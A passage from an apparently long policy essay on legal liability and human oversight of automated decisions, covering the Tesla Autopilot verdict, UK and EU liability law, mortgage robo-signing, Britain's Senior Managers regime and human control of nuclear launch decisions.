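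This is an economic argument for punitive damages. If the bystanders in the example also won punitive damages in the same proportion as in *Benavides*, the maker would pay about 38% of the harm. Shavell's remedy of raising the damages of victims who recover to make up for those who don't would justify higher damages. But drivers who bear some of the loss also have a reason to watch the road, so it is not obvious that the maker should pay for everything.

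According to Electrek (2026), Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, and dozens of similar cases are in the courts. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, where the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

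The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups support Tesla. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They say three features Tesla left out were not standard at the time: limits on where Autopilot works, cameras that watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Such braking could also make a car stop for no reason and be hit from behind. The groups add that the verdict penalises Tesla for offering a safety feature at all, and so discourages other firms from developing such features.

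Their argument about roads is weaker than their argument about braking. The victims' lawyers pointed out that General Motors was already restricting its Super Cruise system to suitable roads, and that federal crash investigators had recommended such limits in 2017. A maker that fears this kind of verdict could restrict where the system works and suspend drivers who keep ignoring warnings, rather than abandon driver assistance.

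The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict. Failing that, they ask it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla would then owe about $170 million. If the court held that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, makers of Level 2 systems would face a much lower risk of liability in similar Florida cases.

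### Rules that release the person in the driver's seat

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 releases the person at the wheel from responsibility for the driving while the car drives itself. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company called the authorised self-driving entity must then answer to the regulator for how the car drives. Prosecutors generally cannot charge the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", over how the car drove itself. She still has other duties, such as insuring the car, and she becomes responsible for the driving again once the car has warned her and given her time to take over. The government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

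Victims in Britain can also get compensation more quickly. Under a 2018 Act, if an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the car's insurer compensates the victims and can then try to recover the money from the maker. The victims in *Benavides* waited more than six years for a verdict, and Tesla then appealed.

Neither British rule protects the driver of a Level 2 car, who must still watch the road. The 2024 Act therefore makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Tesla's statement about legal reasons would be hard to defend under that rule.

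Some makers have accepted liability without a law requiring it. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz later said it would take responsibility while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, was driving. The early version worked only in motorway traffic at up to about 40 mph. A maker that expects to pay for crashes has good reason to set such limits itself rather than leave them to drivers, as Tesla had.

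Handing control back to a person is still difficult at Level 3. Someone who has been reading for half an hour may have to make sense of a confusing road within seconds, much as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to take over in a crisis. If the law makes her responsible too soon after the car's warning, she is again a driver in name only.

### What each rule leads the maker to do

Suppose a Level 2 system causes $1,000 of harm per car each year if the driver doesn't watch the road and $600 if the driver does. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes and shuts the system off after repeated lapses would cost the maker $150 a year, including lost sales to people who find it annoying. The camera is worth its cost because it prevents $400 of harm. But a maker that pays for none of the harm saves nothing by installing it, and one that pays a third, as in *Benavides* without the punitive damages,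 saves only $132. A maker that pays for all the harm saves $400, so it installs the camera.

Suppose the system improves until it causes $100 of harm when no one is watching it and $90 when someone is. The camera now prevents only $10 of harm, so no maker has a reason to pay for it. The maker then has to decide whether to keep requiring a driver.

Buyers would pay $60 a year more for a car that lets them read or sleep. If the maker already pays for every crash, it gains that $60 by releasing the driver and loses nothing. If the driver is liable, releasing her means the maker takes on $100 of harm. She would also pay for the release because it lowers her insurance premium, but ordinary motor policies often cover far less than a death costs, so the premium might fall by only $30. She would then pay $90 in total for a car that needs no driver, less than the $100 the maker would have to pay out.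 The maker therefore keeps her in the driver's seat, although she no longer watches and adds nothing to safety.

| System | Who pays for crashes | What the maker does |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The driver | Keeps a nominal driver |
| Early | The maker pays a third | Keeps a nominal driver |
| Early | The maker | Installs the camera, so the driver really watches |
| Improved | The driver | Keeps a nominal driver |
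| Improved | The maker | Removes the driver |

A driver has effective authority only while the maker bears full liability and the system still needs her, and it will stop needing her as it improves. Full liability eventually removes even her formal authority, which she would keep if the law shielded the maker from liability.

Automation can also save a company more than it would pay in liability. A taxi company that removes the driver saves a full wage, perhaps $40,000 a year, and would make the change even if it had to pay for every crash. Waymo already runs taxis without drivers in several American cities.

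Removing the driver may be the right result. Passengers still choose where to go, and few people value human steering for its own sake. If a car without a supervising driver is safer than an ordinary driver, a law that kept people at the wheel would lead to more deaths. Musk's comparison with elevators is reasonable for such a car, but in 2019 he was selling one that still needed an attentive driver. The same incentives are more troubling when they apply to a judge or a doctor, because people may want a human to decide even if the machine is more accurate.

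### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends strict product liability to AI systems by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so courts will apply both sets of rules for years.

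The directive could have changed the division of damages in a case like *Benavides*. Under it, a maker cannot pay an injured person less because someone else's carelessness also contributed to the injury. On the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation instead of a third of it, although it could have tried to recover part from McGee. But European awards for injury are usually much lower, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

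It also helps victims who cannot explain how an AI system failed. Htin notes that when technical complexity makes the cause excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume that the AI caused the harm unless the maker rebuts this. The victim must still show that the AI likely caused the harm.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, and damage to property or data. A patient injured by diagnostic software may have a claim under it, but a worker who loses his job because of a bad productivity score has to rely on other rules.

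### Making the enterprise answer

Claims based on fault are one alternative to product liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, points out a gap in the abandoned proposal. According to its preamble, it did not cover harm from a person's own decision when AI had only given advice. The drafters assumed that victims could easily trace the harm to that person. Mayrhofer replies that the person may have no real influence on the decision, and that victims mainly struggle to prove that someone breached a duty. The gap could also have encouraged firms to have employees rubber-stamp the AI's advice, since this might have let them avoid the rules that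 made proof easier for victims.

Mayrhofer concentrates on the firm that organises the joint work of person and machine. A victim can identify the firm more easily than the employee, and the firm can usually pay more, but she does not argue that the law should release the employee from liability. She aims to define what the firm must do, because under German law an employer is liable for its staff's mistakes only if it was also at fault, although the court presumes that it was. French law is stricter on employers.

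German courts require a firm to take precautions that are possible and reasonable. Mayrhofer uses experiments to show what is possible. In one, doctors diagnosed about 77% of cases correctly without AI but only about 55% when the AI gave them wrong advice. In another, people compared the lengths of objects, and the control group answered correctly 98% of the time. Participants who were given wrong advice followed it in 27% of the tasks when they thought it came from AI, and in 19% when they thought it came from people. They followed it less often if a second AI gave the right answer, or if the researchers told them that the work mattered for safety.

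She uses such results to list measures a court could expect from a firm. The firm can have employees write down their own opinion before they see the AI's, show them advice from more than one system, train them to question both the machine and themselves, and tell them how well the system performs. The training has to be balanced, because people can also trust AI too little. In another experiment, participants who had watched a statistical model make mistakes preferred a human adviser even after seeing the model do better.

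This addresses the problem in Tempe, because the firm controls the training, the staffing and the screen. A court could find Uber negligent for giving one person a monotonous job without safeguards, regardless of what Vasquez did with her phone. Htin similarly proposes treating a firm as negligent if it puts a person in charge of an AI system without designing the job for human abilities.

Mayrhofer limits these duties to what is reasonable, which she judges largely by Learned Hand's test of comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. She notes that if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, better review will not reduce the risk much. The firm then has little duty to improve its review. So enterprise liability, like other liability, supports real review only while that review prevents enough harm.

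### California's bar and the insurers' exclusions

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make anyone strictly liable, and defendants can still dispute what caused the injury or how far others were at fault.

Tesla argued that McGee was responsible, not that Autopilot had acted on its own, so it did not need the defence that the law forbids. AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed, would have restricted arguments like Tesla's in hospitals. A defendant in California can therefore still benefit from having a nominal human reviewer, by arguing that the reviewer should have caught the error.

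Insurers are also deciding which AI risks they will cover. According to Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, the January 2026 exclusions for generative AI apply to general liability policies, the standard cover that businesses buy against claims by outsiders. Other insurers have started selling AI-specific policies, with limits in the tens of millions for each organisation. A firm whose policy has the exclusion must either buy this special cover or bear the loss itself. It might also argue that an employee's judgment, not the AI, caused the loss, which would be another reason to have someone sign.

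Bauer asks when insurance helps a client distinguish a firm with skilled reviewers from one without them. A firm can promise to pay if its work is wrong, and this promise costs a skilled firm less because its staff catch more of the AI's errors. In Bauer's model, the part of the promise that serves as evidence of skill is at most W + (1 + λ)qK. Here W is the firm's own capital, K is what the insurer can pay, λ is the insurer's markup, and q is the probability that an audit reveals whether the firm's staff still have the skill.

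Suppose a firm has $1 million of its own and an insurer that can pay $10 million at a markup of 20%. If the insurer never audits, the limit is $1 million, and a bigger policy would not raise it. If its audits reveal the truth half the time, the limit rises to $7 million. Audits also give the firm more reason to keep its people skilled. This result is theoretical, and it depends on insurers being willing to pay for audits of training logs, staff rosters and drills for handling the AI's failures.

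## Named signatories and executives in finance

After the housing crash of 2007, American mortgage companies had employees swear to loan details they had not checked. No AI was involved, but the companies had more cases than their staff could review, and a named person's oath became a formality. Britain responded to the financial crisis of the same period by making senior executives accountable for what happens in their part of a bank. The two cases test whether it is better to name the person who signs or the person who decides how the signing is done.

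### Up to 10,000 affidavits a month

In roughly half of American states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. If nobody disputes the facts, the judge can rule without a trial on the basis of an affidavit, a written statement under oath. An employee of the servicer, the company that collects the payments, typically swore that she had personal knowledge of the loan records and that the borrower had defaulted and owed a stated sum. Lying in an affidavit can be perjury, so the named signer risked prison if she lied.

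Jeffrey Stephan signed such documents for the servicer GMAC Mortgage. He testified that he signed up to 10,000 a month, which would leave about a minute for each even if he did nothing else. In a Maine case in 2010, he conceded that he might not know whether what he signed was true, apart from the due dates and balances. He also did not sign in front of the notary who certified his signature. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states that September, and employees of other large servicers described similar routines, which became known as robo-signing.

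Servicers had little reason to work differently. They usually earn a percentage of the loan balance, often about 0.25% a year, or $500 on a $200,000 loan. That pays for collecting monthly payments but not for much legal work. By 2010, nearly three million properties a year received foreclosure filings. If a proper check takes half an hour, 10,000 checks a month need about 30 people instead of one.

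Most borrowers didn't contest the case, so few courts learned that nobody had checked the file. Servicers argued that the faulty paperwork rarely changed the outcome because the borrowers really were behind on their payments, which was probably true in most cases. But judges accepted the affidavit in place of a trial, so a borrower whose payments the servicer had recorded wrongly needed someone to read the file. Cigna's doctors later signed insurance denials in bulk for much the same reason.

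The companies paid most of the penalties. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. Most of the money went to relief such as lower loan balances, while people who had lost their homes received about $1,500 each. Few individuals went to prison. The best-known exception was Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX, where staff falsified signatures on a huge scale. A federal judge sentenced her to five years in 2013.

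The threat of perjury failed partly because signers were unlikely to be caught, and partly because a signer who took the oath seriously could not have kept up with the work. Stephan would have needed 29 more colleagues, and he could not hire them. The settlement addressed this by regulating the servicers' procedures as well as the affidavits, and by barring servicers from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

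### How Britain names its executives

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to British banks since 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation* (2025), it grew out of the financial crisis and the 2012 scandal over Libor, an interest-rate benchmark that traders had manipulated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, run the regime.

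A firm needs a regulator's approval before appointing anyone to a senior management role, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities that sets out what she is in charge of, and larger firms also keep a map showing how the statements fit together. If a bank's lending software wrongly refuses loans to thousands of customers, the regulator can look up who was responsible for lending and who was responsible for technology.

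The regime has two lower tiers. The first, the Certification Regime, covers staff in other roles that could do significant harm. Firms check every year that these staff are "fit and proper", meaning honest and competent, and about 139,000 people are certified. In the second tier, basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone else.

A senior manager is liable only if the regulator shows that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. This standard resembles negligence. Parliament had planned to make the manager prove that she had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped that idea before it took effect.

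A case at the bank TSB shows what reasonable steps can mean when a firm depends on someone else's software. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, and had not obtained sufficient assurance that the supplier was ready. The PRA expected him to ask for better evidence before the bank relied on the supplier, though not to find the software faults himself. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to an executive who buys an AI system based on its maker's test results.

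### Few cases and mostly favourable opinions

Such cases are rare. Several respondents to HM Treasury's 2023 call for evidence on the regime said the regulators had taken "very few enforcement actions" against individuals. They worried that some senior managers had concluded they could get away with breaking the rules. A few wanted more enforcement. The small number of cases doesn't by itself show whether the regime works, because there would also be few cases if everyone obeyed the rules.

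More than two-thirds of the 83 respondents said the regime had achieved its aims, and they credited it with clearer responsibilities and better governance. Some thought the regulators cared more about process than results. But many respondents were financial firms and their trade associations, and they gave opinions rather than measurements of misconduct. Comparing customers' losses from misconduct before and after 2016 would be more useful, although other rules also changed, so even a large fall would be hard to attribute to the regime.

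### The reviewer or the executive

Whatever these surveys show, naming an executive makes someone responsible who can fund proper reviews. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 200,000 loan applications a year, and 20 reviewers check them. Each reviewer has about 10 minutes per file, but a proper review takes 20, so the bank needs another 20 reviewers, who would cost £800,000 a year. The executive in charge of lending can authorise that spending, but a reviewer can't, however much she fears punishment.

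The executive would also be spending the bank's money to protect herself. Suppose a ban from the industry would cost her £5 million in future earnings, and hiring the reviewers would cut her annual bonus by £40,000. She gains by hiring them if it reduces her yearly risk of a ban by more than 0.8 percentage points. But if regulators banned only ten of every 10,000 senior managers a year, the average risk would be 0.1%, and eliminating that risk would not be worth the lost bonus. Executive liability can be a strong incentive, but only if regulators impose it often enough.

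Evidence about an executive's choices is also easier to collect than evidence about a reviewer's thoughts. A regulator can multiply the number of files by the time a proper review takes, then compare the result with the hours the firm paid for. At GMAC, this comparison would have revealed the problem without anyone asking Stephan what he had read.

One drawback is that an executive who fears an investigation may order a policy, a training course and a monthly dashboard, and file them as proof of reasonable steps, while reviewers still get only ten minutes per file. Responsibility may also be unclear when the head of lending uses a model that the technology department bought and the risk department approved. The Statements of Responsibilities reduce this problem only if whoever wrote them had such systems in mind.

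The reviewer could also have too little reason to check if only the executive is named. In the flight simulator experiments, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for accuracy. A sensible division of responsibility would make the reviewer answer for what she controls, such as whether she opened a file she claims to have read, and make the executive answer for the workload, the training and the choice of software.

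An executive's liability doesn't reserve individual decisions for people either. If she can show that the software makes fewer mistakes without human reviewers, removing them may be a reasonable step. She would then keep effective authority over how the bank decides, without anyone having effective authority over a particular loan. A legislature that wants a person to decide each case would still need to ban sole reliance on AI, and it could hold the executive responsible for whether the reviews were real.

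### Applying the regime to AI

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Britain has no AI-specific rules for financial firms, so regulators apply their existing ones. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what happened (*Artificial intelligence in financial services*, 2026). The committee wanted the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish guidance by the end of the year on how well senior managers must understand the AI systems they oversee, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026).

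Some in the industry say it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect a manager to have some understanding, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). How heavy the burden is depends largely on what managers have to understand. Few executives could explain how a neural network reaches a particular score, but any of them can find out how often the system is wrong, which customers it serves badly, and how often reviewers overrule it. If the supplier won't provide that information, they can refuse to buy the system.

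The FCA has published examples of good and poor practice instead of making new rules. In July 2026 the Mills Review, which it had commissioned on AI in retail finance, left the Senior Managers regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). The FCA published the examples in October. In them it tells managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and to avoid treating human oversight as "a box-ticking exercise", in the words of National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA had found firms that deployed AI before deciding who was accountable for it, and whose staff had no clear way to challenge a decision when problems emerged.

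According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA expects a firm to be able to say who oversees its AI day to day and who is ultimately accountable. This is close to the division between reviewer and executive described above. But the guidance creates no new requirements and its examples are only illustrative, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). A manager still has to judge for herself how much testing would protect her from a fine.

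In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 86% of 196 firms reported using AI, and 80% of the 105 that answered in full had deployed AI agents. Most of the agents supported decisions that people still made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The survey results describe only the firms that took part.

### Cutting the regime in half

While regulators extend the regime to AI, the government is trying to halve its burden on firms. It proposed this in July 2025 alongside a strategy for growth and competitiveness in financial services. In the April announcement by the FCA (2026), Treasury minister Lucy Rigby promised a "simpler, faster and more competitive system". The first changes were minor, and according to Travers Smith's *Reform Of The SMCR* (2026), they even tightened a few rules.

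The proposals of 22 October 2026 go much further and would abolish the Certification Regime. Firms would no longer need a regulator's advance approval for some senior appointments, including heads of internal audit and chairs of board risk committees. They would vet these people themselves and notify the regulator. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) describes the proposals as supporting growth.

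The reformers' best argument is cost. The FCA estimates that firms spend £434.5 million a year complying with the regime and would save about 53% of that under the reforms, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Ending certification would save £133 million, or about £960 per certified person. Firms with many certified staff told the government that they had to repeat thousands of assessments every year, and several respondents said the certificate had become "a formality", according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). If these respondents are right, part of a system meant to create personal responsibility had become rubber-stamping, and cutting it would lose little.

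The benefits are harder to measure than the costs. British banks paid about £38 billion in compensation for mis-selling payment protection insurance, a product that many customers did not need or could not claim on. If certification reduced the yearly chance of another scandal that size by 0.35 percentage points, it would be worth £133 million a year, but nobody could detect such a small change. The regulators want to remove requirements when the evidence doesn't show that the benefits exceed the costs, and any rule designed to prevent rare disasters will tend to fail that test.

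The cuts could also affect who answers for automated systems. The certified roles include people who approve trading algorithms, and many respondents to the 2023 review argued that algorithmic trading roles posed no material risk to their firms. Under the new proposals, firms would no longer have to check every year that such staff are honest and competent, but they would still have to check when appointing them and whenever there is reason to, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026).

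The FCA would abolish SMF18, a catch-all role for executives whose responsibilities no other senior role covers. Other senior managers would take over those duties, and new rules would let them rely more on delegation to show that they had met their obligations, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026). Suppose an SMF18 executive runs a bank's automated lending unit, and her responsibility passes to a chief executive who oversees ten units. He has more power over the budget than she did but knows less about the software, and he may be able to defend himself by showing that he delegated the work to someone competent.

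Some lawyers warn that letting firms vet more of their own senior appointments could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The FCA accepts that ending certification could create risks and has asked whether it should keep certification for some roles, according to Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026).

Liability rules can therefore loosen under competitive pressure, as bans can. Britain had already relaxed Article 22's limits on automated decisions in 2025, also citing growth. Comparable banks in Britain all face the same Senior Managers regime, but a bank can base an executive in New York instead, so the pressure comes from abroad. Several firms told HM Treasury that Britain's rules on personal accountability deterred foreign candidates, particularly Americans. The government has also held off applying the regime to stock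 exchanges and clearing houses, where opponents had raised the same concern about competitiveness.

Competition doesn't always favour weaker rules, however, because customers may prefer to keep their money in a country where someone is held responsible if it is lost. Just under a third of respondents in 2023 said the regime did no harm to Britain's competitiveness, and many of them thought its high standards attracted business. Respondents also noted that Singapore, Ireland and Australia had adopted similar systems.

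The reforms proposed so far keep the central duty to take reasonable steps. It would still apply to senior managers whom firms appoint without prior approval, and regulators could still punish those who didn't meet it. The larger changes depend on a bill the government introduced in May 2026, and the regulators plan to bring in the final rules in the second half of 2027.

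## Nuclear launch and other decisions that cannot be corrected

British regulators fined TSB's former technology chief five years after the bank's failed move to new software. By then customers had their accounts back, the bank was still in business, and other banks could read the ruling before they changed their own systems. Liability usually follows the damage by some time, so it depends on enough people and institutions surviving to impose it and learn from it. After a mistaken nuclear launch, they might not.

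### What has to survive the harm

For legal responsibility to work, a victim needs a working court and a defendant who can still pay. The same firm, or others like it, also needs a later chance to act on the lesson. Judges also learn from repeated cases. American judges needed years of lawsuits to decide when a careful doctor should order an X-ray.

The threat of legal liability can deter a firm before the first accident, even if there would be no second chance to correct the decision. But a firm that has never seen such an accident has to guess how likely one is, and it will take the threat less seriously if it doubts that the court or its own assets would survive.

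A firm's assets usually run out before it has paid for a catastrophe. Suppose a firm uses AI to design microbes, and a careful human review of each design costs $20,000. Skipping the review adds a one-in-a-million chance of an escape that does $100 billion of harm. That is an expected harm of $100,000, so the review is well worth its cost. But the firm is judgment-proof, because it is worth only $5 billion and can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is one-millionth of $5 billion, or $5,000. By skipping the review, the firm gains $15,000 on average, while society loses $80,000.

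A firm that skips 10,000 such reviews saves $200 million and runs about a 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster. In most years nothing happens, and the savings look like good management. Fear for their own lives gives managers little additional reason to do the reviews. A manager who values her life at $10 million, and would certainly die in the disaster, should pay only $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of it.

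Nobody would pay even the $5,000 after a mistaken nuclear launch. The US Supreme Court held in 1982 that nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts, and a retaliatory strike might destroy the courts anyway. The government can still punish smaller mistakes before a launch happens. In 2007 an American bomber crew flew six nuclear warheads across the country without knowing they were aboard. The following year the defence secretary removed the Air Force's top civilian and its top general over this and another lapse. Such dismissals may make officers more careful, but they can happen only after a lesser error.

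### The case for prohibition

A ban is expensive for a firm that makes 200,000 decisions a year, because it has to pay someone to review each one. A government almost never has to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so reserving that decision for a person costs little in wages. Cooter's rule also favours a ban here, since no court could put a price on the harm.

The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that some command decisions should stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". This argument would apply even if AI were reliable. Reliability would also be hard to prove for a nuclear launch system. A hospital can compare an AI system's readings with thousands of confirmed diagnoses, but there are no confirmed nuclear missile attacks to test a launch system on.

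Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose the system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm only once every ten years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He was right, but one good guess doesn't show that people are generally better than machines at recognizing false alarms.

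The defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a serious argument for the other side in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that faster and stealthier weapons could leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system with responses decided in advance. If an enemy knows that retaliation is certain, the argument goes, it has less reason to attack, and a leader who trusts the system has less reason to launch in haste. But retaliation would be just as certain if the system mistook a false alarm for an attack. A person can wait for a second radar to confirm the first, and a minute's delay would do far less harm than a war that nobody intended.

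### What the United States and China have committed to

Congress first wrote a principle of this kind into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets military policy. Section 1638, reproduced in the AI-law database AGORA as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons.

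The section applies only to the US government and contains no penalty, reporting duty or means of verification. It covers how people carry out a president's decision. Two officers turning their keys would satisfy it, even if the president had ordered the launch because an AI system mistook a research rocket for a missile. Russian radar operators nearly made that mistake in 1995. The section also supports using AI to make early-warning networks more secure and military planning more efficient.

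On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had not made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

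The statement is a political commitment by two leaders, one of whom left office two months later. It creates no legal duty, does not define human control, gives neither side a way to check the other, and leaves out every other nuclear state. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan said the statement did not come from fear that either country was about to give AI control of its weapons, and he called the principle "a good place to start".

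The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" extends this earlier commitment to the advice a president receives, which neither later text clearly covers.

In 2026 several members of Congress tried to turn the principle into a binding ban. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would forbid the Defense Department to use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The bill also restricts autonomous weapons, but lets the defence secretary waive that restriction in extraordinary circumstances if a weapon errs no more often than trained human operators doing the same job. The nuclear ban has no such waiver, so it would apply however good the AI became.

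The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt a stricter proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, which would also have stopped AI from choosing nuclear targets.

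| Text | Status | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal 2025, Section 1638 | Law, but only a statement of policy | Human action in carrying out a president's decision |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Political commitment | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Slotkin's bill, March 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Executing a launch or detonation |
| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Selecting targets and executing a launch |
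| Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | Under negotiation in November 2026 | The decision to initiate a launch or detonation |

The draft may never become law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that a vote to begin debating it failed in the Senate in July, while the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. In late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a compromise, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If Congress doesn't pass a compromise by 3 January 2027, both bills expire.

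For autonomous weapons in general, the House committee's version relied more on naming people. It told the Pentagon to adopt procedures that identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The Senate draft sets more detailed requirements, such as a way for operators to intervene, records of how a system selected its targets, and a central database of failures and near misses. The database would help officials learn from small errors before a large one occurs. But according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

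Even a binding ban would be difficult to enforce against a president who ignored it. The War on the Rocks commentary *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress can compel a disobedient administration only through funding, oversight and impeachment. All of these take at least weeks, so they might stop the Pentagon from building an automated launch system but could not stop one already in use.

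### A promise that rivals cannot check

Satellite photographs of missile silos cannot show whether a person controls the launch. To confirm that, a foreign inspector would have to examine the command system, which a nuclear state has strong reason to hide because an enemy could use the same knowledge to disable it. Engineers could also change the software after the inspector left. Even an inspector who saw an officer at the console would not know whether the officer could refuse the machine's recommendation or had only thirty seconds to approve it.

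A government that keeps its promise not to automate launch decisions must worry about a rival that doesn't. Suppose two states would each prefer that neither automates, but each fears that if only its rival does, the rival could strike first and still be sure of retaliating. Both may then automate as a precaution, which leaves both less safe. A bank that suspects a competitor of breaking the law can complain to a regulator, but states have no authority above them that could inspect both and revoke a licence.

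This pressure may be weaker for the launch decision itself than for most military uses of AI. A state that hands that decision to AI risks starting a war by mistake, and few leaders want to give up that much power. Sullivan remarked that neither country was planning to hand it over, which suggests that the 2024 promise required little change from either side. The promise has not yet been tested in a crisis where one side thinks automation would help it survive.

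The pressure is stronger in the work that leads up to the decision, where speed is clearly useful. In a January 2026 strategy memo on military AI, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo sets a general approach and does not propose automating nuclear launch. But an officer who follows it has good reason to use AI in warning, intelligence and planning, where the proposed launch bans would still allow it.

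### AI that only advises

A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons does not see the incoming missiles herself, so she relies on others to tell her how many there are, where they came from, how reliable the sensor readings are, and how she can respond. If AI prepares all of this, she keeps formal authority over the launch, but her effective authority depends on whether she has any information that would let her doubt the AI.

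*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Section 1638 keeps the intervention with people by requiring them to carry out the order, and the Senate draft keeps the decision with them. Neither reserves the sensing for people, so false information could pass through both safeguards and reach officers who follow the law exactly.

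AI advice could also make a mistaken launch less likely. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a president may have only ten minutes left once officials have confirmed an alarm. If AI interprets the data in one minute instead of the six that human analysts might need, she has nine minutes to think instead of four. She could use the extra time to call the other side or wait for another sensor. But the analysts might have noticed something odd during their six minutes, and a commander under pressure might use the saved time to prepare a faster response.

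The European court's test for credit scores doesn't help with nuclear launches, because it requires a record of many decisions. There is no record of real launch decisions, so nobody can calculate how often a president overrules the machine.

A ban could cover more of the process, as Gillibrand's does by including the choice of targets. A ban on all AI that informs the decision would be much harder to justify, because it might remove software that recognises false alarms and would have to define which of the many computers in a warning network count as AI.

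### Making a firm pay for the disaster that hasn't happened

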